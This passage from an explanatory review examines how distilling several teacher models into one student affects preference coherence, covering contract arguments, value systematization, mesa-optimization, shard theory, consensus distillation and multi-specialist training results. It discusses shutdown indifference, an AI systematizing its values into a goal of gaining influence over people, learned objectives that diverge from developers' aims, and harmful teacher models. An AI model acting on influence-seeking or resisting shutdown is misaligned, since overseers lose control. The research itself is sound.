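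If the random draw lets David keep his veto, pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked. But both now rank above mushroom, so a utility function can treat them as tied without contradiction. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can gain this way whenever they all prefer one option to another but cannot agree on how either compares with a third. Such a group has a reason to keep signing contracts until one utility function describes it. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive argument and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

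They also name several weaknesses. John and David never accept a worse pizza now in the hope of a better one later, yet they sign a contract purely for its future benefits. This makes more sense if a designer or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance and the agent then just acts on them. The argument also assumes that John and David expect the same offers. If they disagree about which swaps are likely, there may be no lottery that both find attractive. They could bet against each other instead, which is close to what happens in Critch's example of the robot and the cake.

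### Can an agent keep its gaps?

Thornley replied that the argument assumes a particular rule, under which members can veto each swap without considering later ones. A group could instead compare whole sequences of swaps, and rule out any sequence if another is at least as good for every member and better for one. Suppose John and David have mushroom and can get pepperoni only by first taking anchovy. If they plan ahead, they take the anchovy and then swap it for pepperoni, which gives them the benefit of the contract without ranking anchovy against any other topping.

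Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that an agent can weigh possible offers by their probabilities, and that missing an opportunity it never knew about gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley acknowledged that this does not answer the case in which something other than the agent sets its preferences. A training process could respond to losses that the agent never sees.

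*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent can plan with gaps in its preferences without ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain, including under uncertainty. To do this, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from where it stands, discards any that were worse than another of those plans at an earlier point, and picks freely among the rest. Its preferences must not contain a cycle in which at least one preference is strict.

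Petersen argues that, although each refusal restricts later choices, the rule does not gradually fill the gaps if the agent knows which situations might arise. When unexpected options appear, some gaps can close, but there is a proven limit on how many. For example, suppose an agent can compare any two pizzas and any two holidays, but never a pizza with a holiday. However many choices it faces, there will always be at least one pizza and one holiday that it can choose freely between.

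Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves just like an agent with complete preferences, and that behavior is what matters for safety. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a preference, because the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same decision again. For example, a mule that cannot compare hay with water may walk steadily towards the hay today and towards the water tomorrow.

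Both points apply to a distilled student. Within a single conversation, a student with gaps in its ranking could look identical to one with a complete ranking. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to restart the conversation many times and slightly improve one of the options.

### What imitation does with vetoes and cycles

A distillation loss penalizes only the distance between the student's probabilities and the target, so it does not penalize a student for being exploitable. If the target contains a cycle of preferences, as it can when a different majority of teachers decides each pair, a student that removes the cycle has a higher loss than one that copies it.

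The difference can be small, though, as it was for the reward model that gave X, Y and Z equal scores. So while imitation protects the cycle, modest pressure from another source could be enough to remove it.

Vetoes are harder for the student to copy than cycles. Suppose that one teacher accepts a swap 99% of the time and the other refuses it 99% of the time. The arithmetic pool, the geometric pool and the plain minimum rule all give the student a 50% target, so it learns to accept the swap half the time, whereas a veto would make it keep what it has. The base-relative minimum, which falls back on the base model when teachers move in opposite directions, would act like a veto only if the base model usually refused swaps.

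Accepting swaps at random is worse than using vetoes. Suppose that John and David are teachers, and that each accepts a swap with probability σ(3d), where d is the utility he would gain. A student accepts each swap with the average of their probabilities, and starts with a pepperoni pizza. If it is offered mushroom, it accepts 4.7% of the time. But if it is offered anchovy and then mushroom, it accepts both swaps 23% of the time, and ends up with a pizza that both teachers like less than pepperoni. The committee with vetoes would never end up with a pizza that both teachers like less than the one it started with.

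Under the geometric pool, the student makes both swaps only 3% of the time. With fixed weights, this pool ranks options by their average utility across the teachers. John and David's averages are 4 for sausage, 2.5 for pepperoni, 2 for anchovy, 1.5 for mushroom and 0 for cheese, the same order as in their contract. So a laboratory can sometimes get the unified ranking from the target, with no bargaining inside the student. This depends on the doubtful assumption that the teachers' confidence reflects how much they care.

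### Pressures after distillation

After imitation, many laboratories train the model further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to get higher scores on tasks and can directly penalize wasted effort. For example, a programming agent that prefers design X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X might keep rewriting the same code on a long task until it ran out of time. Training on the resulting low scores would probably stop the loop.

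But it could stop the loop in two ways. The agent might come to rank the three designs consistently, or it might keep its cyclic preferences but learn never to rewrite the same code twice. The second solution resembles Thornley's policy of remembering what one has refused. A better score on the task would not show which solution the agent had learned.

Reinforcement learning also acts only on situations that occur in training. Gustafsson's argument counts against a set of preferences if one possible situation would exploit it, but a situation that never arises cannot lower a score. If blunt and gentle answers score equally well, training on that score doesn't push the student to settle the disagreement between its teachers. Thornley made a similar point about gaps in reply to Wentworth and Lorell. If situations where favoring one option leads to a loss are exactly as common as situations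 where favoring the other does, committing to either does not reduce the risk of loss.

Reflection could also unify a student. A student that reasons before it answers might notice that it has favored conflicting values and decide which should take priority. That decision would apply only to the current conversation, and the student might decide differently in the next one. It would last longer if developers trained the student on its own reasoning. An agent with a gap in its preferences would have little reason to resist this, since filling the gap would not lead it to choose anything it currently considers worse than an alternative.

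The most direct pressure comes from the developer, who could fix the weight given to each teacher, write down which value takes priority, or train the student to score options one at a time, which makes cyclic preferences impossible. But a developer might also want gaps in the student's preferences. Thornley has proposed giving AI agents no preference between outcomes in which someone shuts them down and outcomes in which nobody does, so that they will not spend resources on influencing the shutdown button. Wentworth and Lorell developed their argument about contracts in response to this proposal. If Thornley is right, making a student more unified could remove a useful safety property.

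### Value systematization

Another possible pressure comes from how networks learn. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarianism is the clearest human example. Someone who once valued honesty, kindness and fairness separately may come to care mainly about welfare, and then treat honesty as a usually reliable way to promote it. Physics changed in a similar way when Newton's mechanics became a special case of relativity.

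Ngo describes a balance between simplicity and conservatism (keeping the values and goals one already has). Both could plausibly arise in neural networks. Training favors simple solutions, especially with techniques such as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. Training also changes a network in small steps, so its existing values should change slowly. Ngo compares the process to grokking, in which a network that seemed to have stopped improving suddenly generalizes much better after further training.

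Suppose teacher A favors blunt answers to patients and teacher B favors gentle ones. A student distilled from both might learn a single principle, such as "say what will help this patient act", which recommends bluntness before an urgent operation and gentleness after a bereavement. If the student applied this principle everywhere, its preferences would be unified, but they would differ from A's when the principle recommends gentleness and from B's when it recommends bluntness.

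The principle need not be benign. Ngo's main concern is an AI that learns to build emotional connections and to appear trustworthy, and then systematizes these into a goal of gaining influence over people. The same training data could support either a good or a bad generalization, and it would be hard to predict which one a network will form.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only the acquisition of money if money is the only resource in its later training. Similarly, a student trained to settle its teachers' disagreements in medicine might learn a rule about patients that doesn't apply to law.

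Ngo expects AIs to systematize less than people, because human brains are much more limited in size and data and so need simplicity more. By that reasoning, a small student should systematize more than its large teachers. Ngo also suggests that the process may start only when an AI meets unfamiliar situations, just as a politician may think seriously about how to use power only after winning an election. So a student could reproduce its teachers' disagreement throughout distillation and become unified later, when nobody is comparing it with them.

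With imitation, though, the simplest principle behind all of the student's training targets might be "answer as the teacher for this kind of question would". Ngo argues that we should judge a value's simplicity by the concepts an agent already has, and a language model already has concepts for different kinds of author. A student that systematized around this principle would have a single rule but still favor bluntness in one conversation and gentleness in the next.

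### Objections to value systematization

A commenter on Ngo's post asks why a mind would replace its values at all. If it cares about X, Y and Z, then finding a simpler value W that generates them gives it no reason to start caring about W instead. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. The commenter also points out that the human examples come mostly from people doing moral philosophy, so they are weak evidence about what a training algorithm does.

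Ngo answered that separate values leave many cases undefined. Someone who values both honesty and kindness has no procedure for deciding when the two conflict, and may not even have a clear idea of what counts as a lie. A broader value can settle such cases, so a mind that corrects parts of its thinking that make no sense will tend to adopt one. The critic replied that people with conflicting duties hesitate but still choose.

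For distillation, the critic seems to be right about familiar questions. A student always outputs some probability for each answer, and the target specifies that probability even when the teachers disagree, so there are no undefined cases to repair. Ngo's explanation is more plausible for questions unlike any in the training data, where the student has to extend its teachers' preferences somehow.

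Other replies suggest that conflicts can make values more complicated rather than simpler. A mind could handle a clash between two rules by adding an exception. Chess players seem to improve this way, starting with simple values for the pieces and learning many exceptions that depend on the position. A student could similarly learn which teacher to follow in which circumstances. One reply cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that educated Westerners are especially inclined to justify moral judgments by a single principle of avoiding harm. If systematizing is partly a cultural habit, some learning systems may not do it. Ngo concedes that people rarely systematize their taste in food and that the whole theory is very speculative.

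### Learned optimizers and shards

Value systematization is one of several theories about how goals form in training. Another, proposed by Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, is that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer. The network would search for actions that do well according to an objective it had learned, instead of storing a separate response for each situation. They warned that this objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on. They expected mesa-optimizers to be more likely when tasks are varied and training favors compact solutions, because one general search procedure can replace many special rules.

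A student distilled from many specialists fits that description quite well. If it learned to search with a single objective, its preferences would be unified, and the objective would probably be a compromise that roughly predicted its teachers' choices. But the student could also use one search procedure with different objectives. It could search for what teacher A favors in medical conversations and what teacher B favors in legal ones, just as one chess program can play either side.

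In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, an agent's behavior depends on which of its shards are active and how they interact. A shard is a motivation that training has strengthened in certain contexts and that becomes active in similar ones. Under this theory, a student of A and B would have some shards resembling A's preferences and some resembling B's. It would favor A's answer where the shards resembling A's preferences were strongest, and something in between where both kinds were active.

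Ngo finds this picture broadly compatible with value systematization, but thinks its supporters underestimate how much can change when shards negotiate. Some shards might lose nearly all their influence. For example, a person who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it is useful. John and David's contract is less drastic because both gain from it. Motivations inside a network might not reach such a fair agreement, or be able to make agreements at all.

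The theories can also describe successive stages. In a model that the critic of Ngo's post once held but later gave up, training first produces many habits that work in particular contexts. When a general search procedure develops, it needs a goal. No single habit is a good guide to what training rewards, but a weighted sum of them is better, so training gives the network a drive to work out what its habits have in common. For a distilled student, that sum would resemble a pool of its teachers' preferences. The critic now prefers a simpler explanation, in which agents keep their original values but translate them into broader terms whenever they reason about larger systems.

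For a student of a blunt teacher and a gentle one, the theories suggest different behavior:

| Theory | Where the teachers often disagreed in training | On an unfamiliar topic |
|---|---|---|
| Value systematization | Close to the target, perhaps with a shared principle behind it | One principle, applied even where both teachers would object |
| Learned optimization with one objective | A compromise that fits the target imperfectly | The same objective, pursued by new means |
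| Shard theory | Blunt or gentle, depending on which context is active | Whichever teacher's contexts the topic most resembles |

These predictions are loose enough that each theory can fit many results. They differ most on unfamiliar topics, so a test there would be most informative. An experimenter could train the student on disagreements about medicine and law, then ask about pets' illnesses, a topic that resembles medicine but appeared in neither set of training data. If small cues in the wording, such as a clinical or legal term, switched the student between blunt and gentle answers, that would favor shard theory. If the answers depended on what would help the owner act, regardless of those cues, systematization would be more likely. Repeating the test after reinforcement learning on unrelated long tasks would show whether the pressure towards unity comes from imitation itself or from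 later training.

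## When has imitating a group made a model more consistent?

Models that imitate a group have sometimes been more consistent or more accurate than any of its members. In the clearest cases, the members share a goal and differ mainly in their mistakes.

### Chess players with different mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given the moves as text, without the rules or a board. Zhang and colleagues then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not beat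 its cap.

The low temperature was essential. If every player is equally likely to have made the move in a given position, a perfect imitator's average result at a temperature of 1 equals the average of the players' results, so it cannot beat the best player. But suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10% of the time. The imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but it always does at a temperature near zero. Zhang and colleagues call this an implicit majority vote, although strictly it is a plurality vote.

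Most of the benefit came from a few positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

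A vote cannot remove a mistake that most players make. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions to explain why the model capped at 1500 didn't outperform its players. The moves were less varied at higher caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Three caps are not much evidence for this explanation, but diversity and low temperature were also both needed in a simulation with artificial experts.

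Presumably all the players were trying to win, so the model never had to reconcile different goals. The experiment also did not test whether the model had a consistent style. If cautious players dominate the data in some openings and aggressive players in others, a vote in each position would produce a model that switches between the two styles.

### Combining what different sources know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the conditions more closely with made-up facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each know some of the facts and have false beliefs about the rest. They turned these beliefs into short texts and used them to train GPT-2, a small and old language model. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature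 of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The correct answer is the most common one because about 20 experts agree on it, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues call this skill denoising.

It fails when non-experts share a misconception, but a model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know. The paper calls this skill selection. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert different specialties. With enough experts who mostly kept to their specialties, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

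For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model that matches the data can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a and r_b are the experts' expected scores on a question, and g_a and g_b are the shares of the training text on that question each expert wrote. In other words, the better expert on a subject has to write more about it. Suppose expert A is right about medicine 90% of the time and about law 50% of the time, and expert B is the reverse. Each averages 70% over both subjects. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, it is right only 70% of the time.

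Selection works well for facts because true statements about medicine and law do not conflict. If the two experts' values conflicted, a model trained on the same data would learn to follow each expert's values in that expert's field, as routing does.

Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a person works and another where that employer is based, and the question would ask which city the person works in. They trained a newer model with a billion parameters on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts. The model learned nearly all the separate facts but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it correctly answered more than 60%.

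So a model can learn what each of its sources knows and still often miss what follows from their combined knowledge. This happened even though the experts in this test wrote nothing false and so never contradicted one another.

### Noise and shared errors

Instead of combining many sources, one can combine many attempts by a single model. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on a question into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of individual attempts around that average. One of their formulas uses the same quantities as distillation:

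average of H(y, f) = D_KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of D_KL(f̄ ‖ f)

The distribution f is the model's answer on one attempt, y puts all the probability on the correct answer, and f̄ is the geometric pool of all the attempts. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence, as the paper defines it, is the variance divided by the total error.

For example, suppose a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 on half of its attempts and 0.1 on the other half. The pooled prediction is 50:50, so the bias is 0.69, the variance is 0.51, and the error-incoherence is 42%. If the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.1 every time, its error would nearly double, from 1.20 to 2.30, but its error-incoherence would be zero.

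To test whether averaging helps, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 32 and compared ten groups of the same size. The variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, while the bias, the error common to every attempt, stayed the same. If a model's error were half bias and half variance, averaging 32 attempts would reduce it by 48%. Variance would then make up only 3% of the remaining error, so averaging more attempts would barely help.

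Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is usually impractical when a model acts in the world, because the model cannot undo an action and try again. Distillation could avoid this problem by doing the averaging during training, so that the student gives the group's answer in one attempt.

Even a student with one perfectly consistent teacher can become inconsistent. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an optimizer, a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so variance, the inconsistent part of their error, made up a growing share of the total. They seemed to learn where the optimizer was heading sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. Some of the inconsistency in a student of several teachers may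 therefore have causes other than the teachers' disagreement.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, argues that error-incoherence is a poor measure of whether a model pursues a goal. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever makes a mistake, and a rock would be perfectly coherent. The post is right that "incoherence" is a misleading name, but separating bias from variance is still useful here because it identifies which errors averaging can remove.

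Majority voting can also make errors more common when each voter is usually wrong. If three voters are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 35% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 2% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with majority votes over 64 answers from the same model. For small models, voting reduced accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested.

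Agreement between attempts can be misleading for the same reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and compared their wrong answers. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with more variance, but they mostly compared long and short reasoning by models that already reasoned. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in most of them.

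Teachers fine-tuned from the same base model probably share many of its errors, so a student of ten such teachers could give the same wrong answers very consistently.

### Keeping only what the teachers share

The experiments so far relied on mistakes canceling out. Narang and colleagues instead used consensus rules, which remove a habit unless enough teachers share it. They fine-tuned several teachers from the same base model, each on a different dataset. To write new responses to the training prompts, they used a rule such as the minimum or the base-relative minimum to combine the teachers' distributions at each token, then sampled from the result. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on these responses, so the student did not inherit any teacher's parameters.

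In the simplest test, two teachers both ended their responses with a line starting "Joke:". One also began its responses with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Each teacher assigns almost no probability to the other's prefix at the start of a response, so the minimum rule removes both prefixes and leaves ordinary openings. Both teachers assign high probability to a joke line at the end, so the rule keeps it. Of the student's 320 responses, 301 ended with a joke line and none began with either prefix. When the researchers generated text directly from the combined distribution, the numbers were 305 and zero. With an arithmetic pool, about half of the responses would have begun with each prefix.

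The rule also worked with more teachers. In a trial with eight, each with a different prefix, the combined distribution produced a joke line in 117 of 128 responses and a prefix in none.

Narang and colleagues also tested preferences that were not visible in the training data. They again taught both teachers to tell jokes, but gave one a preference for pandas and the other a preference for eagles by training them on lists of numbers that never mentioned an animal, a form of hidden trait transfer called subliminal learning. With the base-relative minimum, the student ended 86% of its responses with a joke. It named pandas as its favorite animal 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the base model, and eagles 19.6% of the time, compared with 19.8%. With about 2,000 answers per animal, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

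The medical test is closest to a disagreement about values. Four teachers learned the same useful task, which was to work out what a user wants from a short request. Some of them also learned to give harmful medical advice, while the others learned to give good advice in response to the same questions. On their own, the harmful teachers gave bad answers to 39 to 46 of 80 medical requests and the others to between 2 and 5. The base model gave one bad answer. Narang and colleagues varied how many of the four teachers were harmful and counted the bad answers out of 80:

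| Method | One harmful teacher | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-relative minimum, sampled directly | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative minimum | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Average of the teachers' parameters | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| One model trained on pooled data | 17 | 19 | 34 |

All these methods scored between 85% and 88% on the useful task, compared with 66% for the base model. The 80 requests came from only 16 different questions, so gaps of a few answers mean little. But with three harmful teachers, the gap between the base-relative minimum and the simpler methods is large.

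With pooled data or averaged parameters, the harm grows as more teachers are harmful. The quorum rule protects the student only while there are too few harmful teachers to meet the quorum. If three teachers share a harmful habit, a quorum of three passes it on to the student like any other shared habit.

The base-relative minimum kept the student from imitating the three harmful teachers because disagreement from the fourth was enough to restore the base model's probabilities. This helped because the base model happened to give good medical advice. If the base model or all four teachers had been harmful, the rule would not have protected the student.

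Requiring agreement can also remove good habits. When Narang and colleagues left the jokes out of one of four teachers' training data, the minimum rule produced no joke lines in 128 responses. A quorum of three produced 104, and its student produced 115. In another test, one teacher used the label "Joke:" and the other used "Humor:", and the minimum rule kept either label in only 5 of 128 responses. Adding a step that let similar phrases count as support for each other raised this to 111. Without that step, the rule compares words rather than meanings, so two teachers with the same value may appear to disagree if they express it differently.

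The students mostly stayed close to the combined distributions they imitated. With five harmful teachers and one good one, however, the student of the base-relative minimum gave 12 bad medical answers out of 320, compared with 5 from sampling the minimum directly. The student also told 203 jokes, compared with 251. Narang and colleagues caution that they did not match the two tests in every detail, so distillation may not explain the whole difference.

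In *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025) also looked for what teachers have in common, but by averaging parameters. Four teachers solved the same set of about 200 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer. They trained a separate copy of the student on each teacher's solutions, averaged the copies' parameters, and repeated this five times. In all six combinations of student and problem set, the merged student scored higher on two mathematics competitions than a student trained on the pooled solutions or on the best single teacher's solutions.

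On one of the problem sets, a student with 30 billion parameters scored 80.6% with repeated averaging, 78.7% with the best single teacher and 76.7% with the pooled solutions. Shen and colleagues had already discarded every wrong answer, so the teachers differed only in how they reached the right one. This may explain why averaging parameters worked here but kept much of the harm in the medical test.

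### Repeatable answers and coherent preferences

In each of these successes, either the sources had a common answer to converge on or someone settled the dispute before training the student. Chess players share the goal of winning, and the fictional facts and mathematics problems have correct answers. The base-relative minimum resolved the medical dispute by its choice of default, so the student imitated a target that no longer contained the disagreement.

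None of these experiments tested whether the student's choices fit a single ranking. Asking for a favorite animal shows whether the student inherited one teacher's favorite, but not whether it would choose consistently between pandas and eagles, eagles and otters, and otters and pandas.

Methods that make a model's answers more repeatable can make its preferences less coherent. A student distilled from the arithmetic pool of A, B and C would repeat the group's preference cycle every time if it were sampled at the near-zero temperature that helped the chess models.

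Similar cycles occur in existing models. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, Chawla and colleagues found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Taking a majority vote over many answers to each question would make this cycle appear more consistently.

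Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, did measure preference coherence after training on a group's judgments. They used comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two summaries, and flipped 10% of the choices at random to simulate noise. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on these noisy comparisons. For another copy, they first ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and then generated new comparisons that all fit the ranking. To test a model, they checked whether its choices among five summaries contained a cycle:

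| Training data | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice when the order was swapped | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Comparisons that fit a ranking | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |

Choosing by coin toss would avoid a cycle in only 12% of such sets. Most of the improvement came from training on the noisy comparisons, so imitating a group's judgments made the model's choices more coherent even when those judgments still contained contradictions. The further gain from the ranking is harder to interpret, because using the ranking also doubled the number of comparisons.

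This is the best evidence here that imitating a group can make preferences more coherent, but the people in the group hardly disagreed. Before Liu and colleagues added noise, 98.4% of the sets they checked in the human data had no cycle. The noise they added was random flips, which are easier to remove than a real difference in values.

The models may also lose this coherence when they reason before answering. In a separate test on summaries, an untrained Llama 3 8B avoided cycles in 91% of sets when it answered directly but in only 65% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may apply different standards in different comparisons when it reasons. They did not report whether their trained models had the same problem.

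Ranking by wins and losses would not settle the dispute among A, B and C, because X, Y and Z would tie, as they did under the reward model's scores. The researchers would then have to choose a teacher themselves or leave the student's answers to chance.

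## What happens when laboratories distill several specialists into one model?

In 2026, many laboratories finish training a large language model by distilling specialists in mathematics, programming and other domains into it. This is usually called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. The resulting model usually performs almost as well as each specialist in that specialist's domain. But the method works best when the specialists are closely related, and the usual tests cover only one domain at a time.

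### How the training works

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe three stages. The laboratory first fine-tunes a base model on examples from every target domain. It then makes one copy per domain and trains each by reinforcement learning, with a reward suited to that domain. For example, the mathematics copy is rewarded for correct final answers, while the programming copy trains in a sandbox where it can run its code.

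In the last stage, the student starts from the same fine-tuned model as the specialists did. It writes an answer to a prompt, and the prompt's domain label determines which specialist scores it. That specialist computes the probability it would have given to each token of the answer. The reward for each token is

log p_specialist(token) − log p_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the reward is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist instead gives it 0.05, the reward is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. Averaged over the student's own text, these updates lower the divergence from the student to the specialist. The other specialists have no influence on that answer.

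Laboratories adopted this method because models trained in other ways lose skills. Reinforcement learning on all domains at once tends to improve some skills while weakening others, and training on one domain after another makes the model lose some of what it learned first. A specialist also scores every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the student reached its specialist's level at following instructions after about 25,000 practice answers in that domain, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to get close.

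### Which models use it

The method's name comes from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built by the Chinese company Xiaomi. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it replaced its earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. Hugging Face describes the same approach for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and a variant for GLM-5. GLM-5's developers trained it by reinforcement learning in successive phases, then distilled from an earlier version of the model to restore skills that had weakened along the way.

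*MOPD-Router* (2026) adds Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 to the list, and notes that most implementations choose the teacher by the prompt's domain label. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for semiconductor engineering, uses four specialists made by fine-tuning on examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's published loss is a weighted sum of the student's divergences from all the specialists. If every specialist scored every answer and the weights were fixed, the target would be the specialists' geometric pool. But DeepSeek says the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task. Its software also sorts training samples by specialist, so that it needs only one specialist's output layer in memory at a time. So DeepSeek probably routes each prompt to one specialist too.

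DeepSeek also trained specialists to reason for different lengths of time. In the finished model, the format of the response marks which reasoning mode is active, and the longest mode adds an instruction at the start of the prompt. The student therefore has an explicit signal for how long to reason, but it has to infer from the request whether a programming specialist's priorities or an instruction-following specialist's should apply.

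### How close the student gets

Ma and colleagues compared six ways to combine specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. All the models started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. On their scale, 0 is the score before specialization and 1 is the score of each domain's specialist:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.937 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 0.882 |
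| Adding the specialists' parameter changes together | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on answers the specialists wrote | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.328 |

MOPD also gave the most even results, with scores between 0.91 and 0.95 in every domain. Training on one domain after another reached 0.98 in instruction following but only 0.57 in mathematics. When MOPD was used to train the much larger MiMo-V2-Flash, the student beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. Its largest shortfall was 2.2 percentage points, on a test of instruction following.

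The results were much worse when Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with an outside model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was larger and better at mathematics. The student's score on a 2026 mathematics competition fell from 65.3% to 51.6%. With a variant of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the student solved less than 1% of the problems.

At the start of training, the student's average divergence per token was 0.19 from the outside teacher and 0.04 from the specialist that teacher replaced. So MOPD's good scores come from teachers that began close to the student, and they are weak evidence of what would happen with teachers whose preferences differ widely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which transfers only the change that specialist training made to each teacher, not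 the teacher's whole distribution.

### How much the specialists disagree

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, programming and instruction following from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and distilled them into one student. Plain MOPD recovered only 35.6% of the specialists' improvement over the starting model, so they measured disagreement between the specialists directly to find out whether conflict was the cause.

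All three specialists scored every token the student wrote, and disagreement was measured as the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability. The average gap was 0.126, which corresponds to the most favorable specialist giving a token a probability about 13% higher than the least favorable one did. The gap exceeded 1, a probability ratio of about 2.7, for 0.62% of tokens overall, 0.31% on mathematics prompts and 3.9% on instruction-following prompts.

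Gao and colleagues then tested whether conflict was holding the student back by removing the most disputed tokens from the loss. Removing the top 1%, 5% and 20% lowered the student's overall score of 28.05 by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points. In another trial, they used the average of the three specialists' log-probabilities wherever the gap was at most 1, which lowered the score by 0.83 points. They concluded that disagreement over tokens was unlikely to be the main bottleneck.

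Most of the trouble came from differences in answer length. Instruction-following made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged about 400 tokens, compared with 10,500 in the other two domains. Gao and colleagues gave the domains equal weight, then shifted weight towards those where the student was still furthest from its specialist. They also recomputed the student's probabilities before each update. These changes raised the recovered share from 35.6% to 83.4%.

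The disputed tokens are rare, but an answer can still contain many of them. At the measured rates, a typical mathematics answer has about 33 tokens with a gap above 1, and a typical instruction-following answer has about 16. A few such tokens can determine whether an answer stays within a word limit.

A small fraction of tokens can also produce most of a student's improvement. In an experiment with one teacher, *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* kept only tokens to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the student did, which were fewer than 1.5% of the total. The student averaged 64.5% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.1% when it learned from every token. This may be why removing disputed tokens hurt Gao and colleagues' student, since the specialists may differ most on tokens where the student can learn from one of them.

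### When joint training harms one domain

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, reach a different conclusion. They combined a medical teacher with mathematics and programming specialists, and found that conflicting updates to the student's shared parameters were a central problem. Their main student was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Its average scores on four medical benchmarks were:

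| Teachers | Medical score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.01 |
| Mathematics | 45.16 |
| Medicine | 47.90 |
| Mathematics and medicine | 39.45 |
| Programming and medicine | 40.75 |
| All three | 41.03 |

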